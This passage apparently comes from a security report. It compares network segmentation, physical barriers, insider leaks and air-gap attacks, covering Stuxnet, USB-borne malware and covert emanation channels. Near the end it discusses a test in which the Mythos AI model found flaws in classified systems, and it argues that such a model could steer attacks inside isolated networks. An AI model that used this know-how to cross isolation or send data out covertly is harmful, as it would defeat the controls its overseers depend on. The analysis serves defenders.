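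Another possible explanation is that production stopped because office systems failed. A modern car plant depends on these systems to order parts, schedule work and dispatch finished vehicles, so it may have to stop without them even when an effective barrier protects the robots. In that case the plants lacked the ability to operate alone, which IEC 62443 requires from security level 3 upwards. A firewall between the office and plant networks would not have given them that ability.

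In June 2026, *Um mistério de US$ 2,5 bilhões* (Goldman, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Portuguese edition of a *New York Times* investigation, reported on the five-week stoppage and its cost to the British economy. The Star's English version, *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026), reported that a group of cybercriminals had first claimed the attack, but that investigators now saw Russian involvement. British and American investigators were still trying to establish whether the Kremlin had ordered or tolerated the attack. *Russian Hackers Accused of Destructive Attack on Jaguar Land Rover* (Muncaster, 2026) listed the signs of Russian involvement experts had pointed to, including unusual ransomware and the timing of the attack.

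According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the investigation found that the hackers had entered months earlier through flaws in outdated software and waited until just before a major launch of new models. They told the company not to contact the authorities and promised to get in touch within 72 hours, but they never demanded money. If this is correct, outdated software and a long undetected intrusion are the two failures with some public evidence. Nobody outside the investigation can yet judge whether a missing barrier mattered more.

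### What the losses cost

| Victim | Cost | Source of the figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | $292 million, or $202 million after insurance | Company's annual report, March 2017 | Losses that banks and customers could not recover |
| Equifax | About $1.4 billion, including better security and money set aside for legal claims | Company's results, May 2019 | Time and losses of the people whose data was stolen |
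| Maersk | $250 million to $300 million | Company's annual report, February 2018 | Losses of customers whose goods were delayed |
| HSE | €51 million in 2021 | Comptroller and Auditor General, 2022 | Staff time, independent hospitals and delayed treatment |
| Jaguar Land Rover | £1.9 billion across the British economy | Cyber Monitoring Centre, October 2025 | The company's overseas operations and foreign suppliers |

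The first four of these figures count mainly what the victim spent, while the last is a modelled estimate of losses at more than 5,000 organisations, so they are not comparable. The Cyber Monitoring Centre gave a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, assuming that full production would return in early January 2026. It estimated that each week of stopped production cost Jaguar Land Rover's British manufacturing £108 million, or about £540 million over five weeks. InternetUA's summary gives a much lower figure for the company's own loss, about $350 million.

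The HSE's total is the least complete. The HSE could not say how much staff time went into keeping paper records and typing them up. The state auditor found that nobody had determined the full cost, and that the pandemic made it hard to separate out the effect on waiting lists. The HSE eventually wrote to 90,936 people about the attack. According to RTÉ's *HSE begins offering compensation to victims of cyberattack*, in December 2025 it began offering compensation, reportedly €750 each, to about 620 people who had taken legal action. If all of them accepted, the total would be about €465,000 before legal costs.

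### Why institutions leave networks joined

The HSE's main reason for having a flat national network was convenience. PwC found that the design was meant to let staff easily reach the applications they needed. The trust connections served a similar purpose by letting doctors in independent hospitals use national records without a second login. Such access matters in a hospital, where a delay in finding a scan can harm a patient. Any replacement has to provide the same access through a limited number of controlled routes, which first requires finding out which connections staff use.

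In Ireland it was also unclear who could impose such a change. Hospitals controlled their own computers to varying degrees, and no common rules set the minimum security for joining the network. Each hospital therefore bore some of the risk from other hospitals' decisions but could not overrule them. The HSE's chief information officer had held the post on an interim basis since 2018 and had little authority over the other organisations.

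Old equipment made the work harder. The HSE had more than 30,000 computers running Windows 7, which was past Microsoft's normal support, and it could not move many of them to a newer system until it upgraded the national medical imaging software. More than a third of its servers were also past normal support. Old programs often expect open connections to other machines, so a new boundary can stop them working. Yet these machines most need a boundary, because their owner cannot fix new flaws in them.

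Mergers create a similar problem. The House committee's report on Equifax described a company that had grown quickly through acquisitions and accumulated a complicated mix of systems. The dispute portal was part of a system dating from the 1970s. A company that buys another usually wants to combine their data and staff quickly, and joining the two networks is the easiest way to do it. Separating them later interrupts work and produces no new product.

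Managers may also have little personal incentive to separate networks. According to Greenberg, Maersk's security staff had warned about the lack of segmentation, and the company had approved and budgeted for improvements before NotPetya. But the work was not among the performance targets that determined senior IT managers' bonuses, and they never carried it through. People PwC interviewed at the HSE complained of a similar problem, a preference for new projects and features over maintaining existing systems.

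The HSE had recorded a 75 per cent chance of a serious cyber incident in its risk register and rated the likely impact as "major", but PwC found that the board had not been fully told how exposed the organisation was. The measures completed before the attack made no material difference to the risk. In 2021 the HSE planned to spend about €200 million on IT, less than 1 per cent of its total budget.

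Dividing a network can also look like poor value to an institution that counts only its own spending. The HSE first estimated that carrying out PwC's recommendations would cost almost €657 million over seven years, about 13 times the cost it recorded for the attack in 2021. The plan covers much more than dividing the network, and the recorded cost omits most of the harm to patients, but a finance director comparing only those two figures might reasonably have postponed the work.

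Private companies face the same difficulty. After the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, some suppliers cut pay or dismissed staff, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the company. Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, told ITPro that every organisation should identify the networks that matter to it and plan for their disruption. But suppliers, customers and taxpayers bear part of the loss, and a company has little financial reason to count their share when it decides how much a network boundary is worth.

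## Investigated losses from physical sites and from insiders

A remote intruder cannot get into a computer that has no network connection, but somebody with tools and enough time can get through almost any wall or lock. Engineers who protect museums and nuclear stores therefore treat barriers as a way to delay intruders. The delay helps only if guards already know about the intruder and are on their way.

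### The time left after an alarm

Suppose a sensor detects a thief. Let *D* be the time the thief still needs to finish the job and escape, *A* the time staff take to decide that the alarm is genuine, and *R* the time guards or police then take to reach the thief. They arrive in time only if

*D* > *A* + *R*

Barriers that the thief passes before the first alarm add nothing to *D*. In the invented museum below, *A* and *R* total 180 seconds.

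| Thief's step | Time it takes | Time left when it begins | Chance that a sensor detects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the fence | 20 seconds | 260 seconds | 50 per cent |
| Cross the garden | 40 seconds | 240 seconds | No sensor |
| Break the window | 80 seconds | 200 seconds | 90 per cent |
| Cut open the display case | 90 seconds | 120 seconds | 99 per cent |
| Escape | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | No sensor |

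An alarm at the fence or the window leaves enough time to interrupt the thief, but an alarm at the display case comes a minute too late. Engineers call the last point where an alarm is still useful the critical detection point, which here is the window. Only the sensors up to that point affect the chance of interrupting the thief. If the fence and window sensors work independently, the chance that both miss the thief is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent, so the chance of interrupting the thief is 95 per cent.

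If the window is replaced with one that breaks in three seconds, the whole theft takes 183 seconds, and the guards arrive in time only if the fence sensor works. Their chance of arriving in time falls to 50 per cent, even though the sensors are unchanged. A full estimate also multiplies this figure by the chance that the guards can stop the thief once they arrive.

### The Louvre

On the morning of 19 October 2025, thieves disguised as workmen rode a mechanical lift to a balcony of the Louvre in Paris. They cut through a window of the Apollo Gallery and took eight pieces of the French crown jewels, which officials valued at €88 million. They also dropped and damaged a crown that had belonged to Empress Eugénie. Officials said the thieves spent less than four minutes inside.

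The culture ministry's inspectors investigated within weeks. Their report is too sensitive to publish, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Enquête administrative confiée à l’Igac à la suite du vol*, but they described their findings under oath in a hearing recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). The window alarm went off at 9:34, within two seconds of the break-in. The control room phoned the local police station at 9:35 and 33 seconds, after a member of staff in the gallery had raised the alarm by radio. (One inspector said the thieves had been inside for only a few seconds at that point, which is hard to reconcile with the time of the window alarm.)

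The gallery's camera showed the control room two masked men with cutting tools, but a lowered blind hid the window they had come through. The police assumed the thieves had entered through the glass pyramid, the main entrance, so they drove that way and passed the thieves leaving. Private guards outside waited more than two minutes to learn that the break-in was on the river side. When the guards got there, they stopped the thieves from destroying evidence, including the DNA that later identified them.

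By the inspectors' account, the guards or police missed the thieves by about 30 seconds. So *A* + *R* exceeded *D* by half a minute, and the museum had several ways to make up the difference:

- **Earlier detection.** An outdoor camera filmed the thieves' preparations, including the lift going up. The control room had too few screens to show every camera and did not bring up these pictures until 9:38.
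- **A stronger window.** The window glass lasted about three seconds, while the display cases held for about two minutes. An audit in 2018 had recommended equally strong glass for both.
- **A faster response.** Precise information about the entry point would have sent the police straight to the river side.

The stronger window is the most convincing of these, because it would have worked even if nobody had noticed anything sooner. It might still have failed if the police had spent the extra time searching the wrong part of a 37-hectare site.

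Camera coverage inside the museum was also poor. *L’établissement public du musée du Louvre* (2025), a report by France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, found that only 183 of the 465 exhibition rooms (39 per cent) had a camera in 2024. But the Apollo Gallery had a working camera, so more indoor cameras would probably not have prevented this theft.

The museum had long known that the window was vulnerable. Thieves had used the same row of windows in an earlier robbery. In 2003 the museum removed the metal grille protecting this one, and it later decided not to put the grille back because it thought firefighters needed the access. Nobody asked the firefighters, who later told inspectors that they would have accepted a grille with an automatic release. In its 2018 audit, the jeweller Van Cleef & Arpels also proposed infrared beams along the balcony and a dedicated camera. According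 to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *La protection du patrimoine national et la sécurisation des musées* (Portier and Corbière, 2026), the audit even described the method the thieves would use.

The museum replaced the display cases but did much less about the windows, which a different department managed. The audit was so confidential that hardly anyone read it, and Laurence des Cars, the museum's president from 2021, said she had not known about it. In its own risk register, the museum rated intrusion as a minor risk, at 8 out of 64, down from 12 a year earlier.

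Between 2018 and 2024 the museum spent €105.4 million on new works of art and €3 million on a security plan that it expected to cost €83 million, so lack of money was not the main obstacle. Portier and Corbière found that the plan was just over two years late, and that managers had refused requests to replace obsolete alarms and cameras because the plan would cover them.

A year after the theft, four main suspects were in jail awaiting trial, but the police had not found the jewels. RTL's *Un commando arrêté mais les bijoux restent introuvables* (2026) described the investigation as stalling. Experts quoted in Naharnet's *One year after Louvre heist, where are the missing jewels?* (2026) thought the best hope was that the thieves had acted alone and hidden the jewels near Paris. But under questioning, the suspects mentioned a mastermind who thought they could have taken more, according to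 Euronews' *Inside the Louvre heist* (2026), and if that is true, somebody else may have the jewels.

The museum has since put the grille back and created a post for a security coordinator who reports directly to its president. Des Cars had left by March 2026. The culture ministry has a small team of police and fire officers who advise museums on security. The Louvre had never asked this team for an audit, and museums did not have to follow its advice. The ministry now plans to make the team's recommendations binding and to suspend some subsidies to museums that ignore them. Portier and Corbière want compulsory audits, perhaps every five years.

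Corbière also argues that museums must not turn into strongrooms, because they exist to show their collections to the public. The Apollo Gallery reopened in July 2026 with better surveillance (Scripps News, *After $102 million jewel theft, Louvre reopens Apollo Gallery with new focus*, 2026) but with no jewellery on display (Otago Daily Times, *Louvre gallery reopens with no jewellery after heist*). The museum has chosen to isolate the remaining jewels, at least for now.

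### Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons, and in 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside and hammered on the wall. A single guard arrived after about 20 minutes, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* by POGO, a US group that monitors government.

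The sensors on the fences worked. The US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the guards knew at once of several alarms but did not promptly send anyone to look. One officer silenced an alarm without looking out of the window. Another searched with a movable camera, which rules prohibited for this purpose, and missed the activists although they were in the picture. The fixed camera that covered the spot had been broken for about six months. When the guards heard hammering, they assumed it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning.

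At the Louvre *D* was too short, while at Y-12 *A* was too long. The fences at Y-12 gave the guards time, but the guards used it up without establishing whether the alarms were genuine. A senior security official thought that frequent false alarms had probably made them complacent. Managers had also come to rely on sending an officer to check whenever equipment failed, and they let this continue while the repair backlog grew.

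Managers dropped an extra barrier during construction, so the site could not delay intruders for as long as its designers intended. One official said the building was strong enough without it, while others blamed the budget. The Inspector General thought such a barrier would have complicated or delayed the intrusion, and perhaps prevented it.

Nobody stole anything, but that is weak evidence that the walls and the guards' response would have stopped thieves with explosives, since the activists had come to protest and did not try to get inside.

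Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical equipment within a day, which required repairs to start quickly. It worked to reduce false alarms and began adding barriers around the building. The government also put the guards and the security equipment under one contractor. Two companies had managed them separately, much as two departments at the Louvre had managed the window and the display cases.

### The Manhattan Project

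Fences and alarms are designed to stop thieves who have to break in. An employee with a pass is already inside, and no alarm sounds when they open a file they are entitled to read. The usual defence is compartmentalisation, which reduces how much any one employee can betray.

General Leslie Groves, who directed the US atomic bomb project during the Second World War, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoirs. Y-12 began as a wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, where thousands of operators adjusted dials without knowing what the machines produced.

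Compartmentalization slowed the scientists down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that they were late to realize they could make enough uranium-235 for a bomb, because the relevant facts were in different compartments. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later described in a lecture a group of technicians who did calculations without knowing their purpose and finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project to them, they finished nine in three months. They also changed their methods, so the explanation may not account for all of the speedup, but Feynman said that many of the improvements were the technicians' own ideas.

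Compartmentalisation could also be dangerous. Feynman described how staff at Oak Ridge stored uranium in solution without knowing that water slows neutrons, which greatly reduces the amount needed to start a chain reaction. They knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and believed they were safely below that amount. Los Alamos had to persuade the army to let Feynman tell the staff some of the physics before they could redesign the plant to prevent an accident.

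Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, persuaded Groves to let scientists there talk freely to one another. The army isolated the whole laboratory, rather than the scientists from one another, by putting it on a remote plateau with guards, fences and censored mail. This depended on everyone inside being trustworthy, as did the closed environment that Willis Ware's task force later recommended for shared computers.

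Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had fled to Britain, had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941. He came to the United States with a British team in late 1943, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he could be trusted. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium until it explodes. In June 1945, a month before the plutonium bomb was first tested, he gave a Soviet courier a description of it.

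Stricter compartments could not easily have stopped him, since nobody can calculate how a bomb implodes without knowing its design. Compartments did limit him earlier. According to British notes of his 1950 confession, he knew little about plutonium while he worked in New York on one method of enriching uranium. Compartments also limited other spies, such as David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos who could supply only rough sketches of parts he had seen in the workshop.

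In 1951 a congressional committee estimated that atomic espionage had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Such estimates are uncertain, because Soviet scientists were capable and used the stolen information partly to check their own work. Better vetting offered the best chance of stopping Fuchs, since British officials had received reports of his communist past and discounted them.

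### From need to know to need to share

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, official opinion turned against keeping information in separate compartments. The government's 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had held information that might have exposed the plot but had not combined it.

The 9/11 Commission's clearest example concerned two of the hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi. In January 2000 the CIA learned that Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the government's watchlist until late August 2001. Even then, the FBI barred agents who were working on a related criminal case from the search for Mihdhar, because officials misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence from criminal investigations. One of those agents wrote in an email that "someday someone will die". The Commission thought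 that finding the two men might have disrupted the plot, but it did not claim that sharing information would certainly have prevented the attacks.

The Commission criticised excessive classification and argued that agencies punished people for sharing too much information but never for sharing too little. It wanted a culture of "need to share" to balance the old rule of need to know. In December 2004, Congress passed a law requiring a system for sharing information on terrorism. Agencies put far more reports on common networks. The State Department made many embassy cables available on SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, which hundreds of thousands of people could access.

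### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning was a 22-year-old army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad. Her job was to study threats in her brigade's area, but she could also use SIPRNet to read cables from US embassies around the world. In early 2010 she copied about 250,000 of them, along with several hundred thousand military reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, and gave them to the website WikiLeaks. She used a program that downloaded cables automatically and carried some of the files out of the secure room on a rewritable CD disguised as a music CD.

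An army investigation blamed poor supervision and lax security in Chelsea Manning's unit, where soldiers routinely brought in discs of music and films. The State Department decided which cables to share, but its officials told the Senate in 2011 that they had relied on the Defense Department to control who used them on its own network. Neither department checked whether an analyst in Baghdad needed the whole collection.

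The State Department withdrew its cable database from SIPRNet. The Defense Department disabled copying to removable media on about 88 per cent of the network's computers and left it enabled on the rest for operational reasons. In October 2011 President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to set up programmes to detect insider threats. These changes made bulk copying harder for ordinary users, but administrators still needed to move files.

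Edward Snowden was one of these administrators. He worked in Hawaii for contractors to the NSA, and in 2013 he gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review said he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to programmes that affected Americans' privacy. It described him using his administrator's permissions to search colleagues' network drives. His job was to keep the agency's systems running, which rarely requires reading what they contain. The review also said he had obtained colleagues' credentials by deception, which he denies. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received the documents, accused the committee of serious errors, and the number Snowden took remains in dispute.

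The NSA announced that two people would have to be present when an administrator copied data to removable media, and that it would cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent. A 2016 audit by the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the agency had carried out only part of its security programme and had not effectively reduced the number of users with special permissions. The disclosures also led Congress to end the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015, after a federal appeal court had ruled that the law did not authorise it. Secrecy had prevented most citizens and many legislators from judging the phone-records programme.

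Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts and had a top-secret clearance because those systems carried top-secret material. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified information, much of it about the war in Ukraine, with acquaintances on the chat service Discord. He typed out some of it and later photographed printed documents he had taken home, which radio shielding around a secure room does not prevent. Prosecutors said he had viewed hundreds of classified documents with no bearing on his role.

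The Air Force Inspector General's August 2023 report found that Teixeira's unit had widened his access. Its leaders encouraged technicians to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand why their work mattered. The report called this improper because it gave technicians more secrets than they needed and made colleagues less likely to question what they were reading. Supervisors had seen Teixeira taking notes on intelligence and had told him to stop, but some deliberately failed to report all they knew to security officials. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

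The Defense Department then ordered tighter control of top-secret documents, equipment to detect phones in secure rooms, and a new office to oversee the monitoring of users. Teixeira leaked far fewer documents than Manning, perhaps partly because of the restrictions on copying, but he may also have wanted fewer. Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, since his colleagues already suspected him.

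### Too much access or too little

Leaks attract more attention than withheld warnings because a leak has a culprit, a trial and a list of documents, while an analyst who never sees a crucial report usually does not know it exists. The 9/11 Commission could reconstruct such a failure only because it had the power to demand records from every agency. The Louvre's forgotten audit came to light in a similar way, after a theft. Institutions that judge their access rules by known incidents therefore tend to make those rules too strict.

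The harm from leaks is also hard to measure. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, said in November 2010 that the leaked cables would have "fairly modest" consequences for US foreign policy. Other officials feared for people who had spoken to American diplomats and soldiers in confidence. It is unclear from either view how this harm compares with the harm from missed warnings, which usually do no damage but are occasionally catastrophic.

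The purpose of information is a better guide to how widely it should be shared than its classification is. A bomb design is useful only to the few people building the bomb, and no reform can recover it once a rival has a copy, so strict compartments make sense even if they slow the work. A report that a suspected terrorist has a US visa may be useless until it reaches an official who recognises the name. The same is true of a warning about a weak window or unsafe storage, which has to reach someone who can act on it.

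Agencies also have options in between hiding a document and giving everyone a copy. The 9/11 Commission had proposed controlling access to individual pieces of data instead of to a whole network, much as zero trust does. In practice, anyone admitted to SIPRNet could often read whatever agencies had put there. An analyst in Manning's position might have needed to search widely and read a few dozen cables from other countries, but she didn't need to copy 250,000. A limit on copying would have prevented most of that loss while preserving most of the benefit of sharing.

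Such a limit would have done little to stop Fuchs, who knew the essential facts from his own work and could write them on a few sheets of paper. Security officials had cleared all four people, so vetting, which AI companies also have to consider for their staff, is not enough by itself either. An institution can reduce the number of people who know a secret that fits in one person's head, but it still has to trust those who do.

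## Attacks on isolated systems in the field and in the laboratory

In most known attacks on isolated networks, staff or contractors unknowingly carried malware into them on a USB drive.

### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on the drive, now known as agent.btz, copied itself onto a US Central Command network and spread to both unclassified and classified systems. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, described the incident in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 and called it the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time.

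Agent.btz could spread between networks without a connection, because it copied itself onto removable drives and staff used the same drives on computers at different levels of secrecy. Getting secrets out was harder, because a program on a classified network could not send them over the internet. Lynn wrote that agent.btz was poised to deliver operational plans to an adversary, but he did not say that it had delivered any.

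Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency. *Wired* reported in August 2010 that some people who had worked on the clean-up doubted this, because the program was a variant of a common worm and did little that a capable spy would want. ESET (2021), a Slovak security company, notes that some researchers attribute agent.btz to Turla, a group that Western governments link to Russian intelligence, but that others are unconvinced. If the doubters are right, the case is more worrying for anyone who relies on an air gap, because an untargeted worm reached classified computers.

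The Defense Department banned removable drives in November 2008 and relaxed the ban in February 2010. According to *Wired*, cleaning the networks took about 14 months. The ban did not stop Chelsea Manning from copying classified files onto a CD.

### Stuxnet

The best-known attack on an isolated system damaged centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The computers that controlled them had no internet connection. In June 2010, a security company in Belarus found the malware, later named Stuxnet, on a customer's computers in Iran. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, though neither government has acknowledged this.

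The malware probably reached the plant through suppliers. The security company Symantec traced about 12,000 infections to five organisations in Iran. In 2014 Kaspersky, a Russian security company, identified the five as Iranian companies, most of which worked in industrial automation. A contractor's engineer could have carried an infected drive or laptop into the plant during ordinary work. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk, citing unnamed intelligence sources, reported that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence had got into Natanz through a front company and delivered an earlier version of the malware.

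Once inside, Stuxnet needed no further instructions, because its makers already knew the plant's equipment in detail. It did nothing to machinery that did not match that equipment. One version closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. A later version raised the frequency of the motors' power supply from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes, and about a month after that slowed the motors almost to a stop. Like the staff at Bangladesh Bank, the operators relied on records that the attackers controlled.

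The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group that analyses inspectors' reports on Iran, estimated in December 2010 that Stuxnet might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant. Centrifuges also break without sabotage, so this figure is uncertain. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that the attack had little lasting effect on the enrichment programme, because Iran's output of enriched uranium kept growing.

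Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. The air gap at Natanz kept the plant off the internet but did not separate it from the contractors' drives and laptops.

### Malware made for isolated networks

ESET reviewed all the publicly known malware built to cross air gaps and counted 17 sets of tools, which it calls frameworks, spanning 15 years. All of them attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Their purpose was espionage, though at least one could also sabotage equipment.

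Attackers used most of the frameworks remotely. They first infected a computer with internet access, often by email, and malware on that computer then infected any drive plugged into it. In rarer cases, the attack involved no connected computer. ESET infers that these attackers had a person on site who prepared the drive, started the malware and collected the stolen files.

Attackers had limited control even after their malware crossed the air gap. About half the frameworks could only send information out, so their makers had to decide in advance what to look for and could not correct a mistake. Most of the others accepted a few simple commands, such as stealing files whose names matched a pattern. An intruder on a connected network can look around and change plans within minutes. An air gap takes away this freedom, so it gives some protection even when malware gets in.

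The count of 17 frameworks in 15 years does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many isolated networks exist or how many attacks went unnoticed. ESET finds new malware largely through reports that its customers' computers send automatically, and isolated computers send none. Several of the frameworks operated for years before anyone exposed them. ESET knew three of the 17 only from leaked documents describing operations between 2013 and 2016, and had never seen a working copy of any of the three.

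The GoldenJackal group shows how such an operation uses an employee as a courier. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes attacks on a South Asian embassy in Belarus, where the company detected the group's tools in August and September 2019 and again in July 2021. The attack needed several trips across the gap:

1. An employee plugged an infected drive into an isolated computer and opened what looked like a folder. This installed a program, which wrote a description of the computer onto the drive.
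2. The employee later used the drive on a computer with internet access. Malware there sent the description to the attackers, who could choose further programs to send back.
3. When the drive returned to the isolated computer, those programs ran without anybody opening anything.

The drive then carried the stolen files out only when an embassy employee next needed it, and the attackers could not hurry this.

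Between May 2022 and March 2024, GoldenJackal used a second set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country. It had some infected computers collect files, others pass on commands and others send the files out. ESET thinks the group was very likely after confidential information, but does not say what it obtained. ESET considers it unusual for one group to build two sets of air-gap tools in five years, because such attacks take far more resources than attacks on connected systems.

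The most recent example dates from December 2025, when the security company Zscaler discovered a campaign it attributes to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes one tool that relays commands and stolen data on removable drives and another that spreads the infection to new computers. Other tools could record keystrokes, sound and video. The bait was an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, so the attackers were probably targeting people interested in North Korea's view of the world. The campaign is good evidence that a state still considers USB drives worth the effort, but it is weaker evidence that the method still works, because Park does not name any isolated network that the tools reached.

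These cases also show that isolation can help an attacker, because an isolated computer gets security fixes late, if at all. More than three quarters of the 17 frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or on a Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. In the ten years before the review, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas noted that an air gap does not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or poor employee habits.

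### The Cloud One breach

Two events in 2026 raised the question of whether US classified systems are still effectively isolated. The first was an intrusion into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which uses services from four commercial companies to run applications for pay, maintenance, munitions tracking and air defence. Cloud One is not air-gapped, but intruders who got deep into it might have looked for a way into the military's separate classified networks.

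Stone and Satter reported on 27 November that technicians had discovered the intrusion during an upgrade within about the past month. According to one of their sources, the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, the software administrators use to start, stop and change everything on a cloud platform. In Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 terms, a control plane is a mechanism common to all users, so divisions between the applications offer little protection from somebody who controls it.

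ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), an Associated Press report from the following day, quotes a person familiar with the incident who called it a minor nuisance that had not affected any classified or mission-critical system. This anonymous person is the only source for the claim that the boundary held. The Air Force declined to discuss the platform's condition with either news agency.

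Some other reported facts are hard to reconcile with a minor nuisance. The Air Force stopped moving more applications to Cloud One and blocked updates to those already there, so staff could not install fixes while companies were disclosing serious new flaws. Some users also lost their administrator rights. One source told Stone and Satter that investigators had called in Cyber Command to assess the damage. The platform's applications include one that combines air defence radar data from across North America, which many people would consider mission-critical. The anonymous person may have meant that the hackers left such applications alone, or may have used the term more narrowly.

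The same person dated the intrusion to early 2026. If this date and the date of discovery are right, the hackers may have had access for more than half a year. In 2023 the platform's leaders claimed a "100% success rate" against attempts to get in.

Stone and Satter could not establish who the hackers were, how far they got or whether they stole anything. It is also unclear whether the hackers tried to reach a classified network. Separation may have stopped them, or they may have been content with what they found on Cloud One, which holds sensitive personnel and logistics data.

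### The Mythos test

The second event was a test. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said that a tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The tool was Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic has released it only to selected organisations. Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and Cyber Command.

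A US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited version of events (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). In this version, Anthropic and US intelligence agencies ran the test together, under a programme that uses Mythos to find flaws so that system owners can fix them. The model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes the event as a test by a friendly team, not an outside breach.

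The two accounts conflict on the main point, because finding a flaw is different from using it to break in. Warner was repeating what a general had told him and may have shortened it. The official was anonymous and may have wanted to play the matter down.

The public accounts do not show whether the test began inside the barrier. It probably did, since agencies cooperating with Anthropic had no need to make the model cross an air gap first, and a model cannot exploit a software flaw on a computer it cannot reach. The agencies could have run Mythos on a classified network or given it copies of the software to study elsewhere. In either case, the test would have measured how well the systems resist an attacker who is already inside or already has their software, not how hard it is to get in.

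Testing from the inside would still matter a great deal, because guards, drive bans and one-way gateways make crossings rarer but some will succeed. If an AI model can find ways through the interior within hours, each of those crossings becomes more dangerous. ESET's review found that attackers were handicapped because they couldn't steer their malware. AI could also remove that handicap, though no known attack has used it this way. A capable model running on the isolated side could examine the system and change plans without waiting for an employee to carry in the next instructions.

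Other models may soon raise the same problem, if they don't already. In June 2026, more than 100 security specialists and executives wrote to the US government that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so.

### Signals that computers give off

All electronic equipment gives off energy as it works, in the form of radio waves, sound, light or heat. Security specialists call these "emanations", and under some conditions an eavesdropper can learn from them what the equipment is doing.

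The US military has known since the Second World War that a cipher machine can leak messages to instruments at a distance. According to a declassified NSA history, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories noticed that a cipher machine produced spikes on an instrument across the room, and that he could read the secret message from them. Officers were sceptical, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment in a building about 80 feet from an army code room in New York. They recorded for an hour and recovered about 75 per cent of the text.

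In 1985 Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch postal and telephone company, published an experiment in which he picked up a computer screen's radio emissions with an antenna and displayed the picture on an ordinary television set. Governments kept such work secret, and companies had generally assumed that eavesdropping on a computer required an intelligence agency's resources. The screens of that time drew a picture line by line, switching an electron beam on and off for each dot, and the rapid changes in voltage produced radio waves similar to a television broadcast. Van Eck had to add only the timing signals that tell a television where each line begins. He estimated that for some screens this might work from as far as a kilometre away.

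Later screens work differently but also radiate. In 2004 Markus Kuhn of the University of Cambridge, using much better equipment than van Eck's, read text from a laptop's flat screen 10 metres away through plasterboard walls.

Van Eck and Kuhn did not need to tamper with the computer, but they could recover only what was on the screen while they were listening, and a signing key rarely appears there.

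### Experiments with malware

Since 2014 Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have published dozens of experiments that start from a different position. They assume that malware is already running on the isolated computer and has found something worth stealing. The malware then makes the computer's emanations vary in a pattern that represents ones and zeros, and a receiver nearby records the pattern. This is a version of the confinement problem in which the two cooperating programs no longer share a machine. The experiments have used many parts of an ordinary computer:

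- **Heat.** In *BitWhisper* (2015), malware on one desktop computer worked the processor hard to warm the case. Temperature sensors in a second computer, up to 40 centimetres away, detected the change. The two computers exchanged between one and eight bits an hour.
- **Radio.** In *AirHopper* (2014), malware changed the picture signal so that the video cable acted as a small radio transmitter. A mobile phone with an FM receiver picked up between 104 and 480 bits per second from one to seven metres away.
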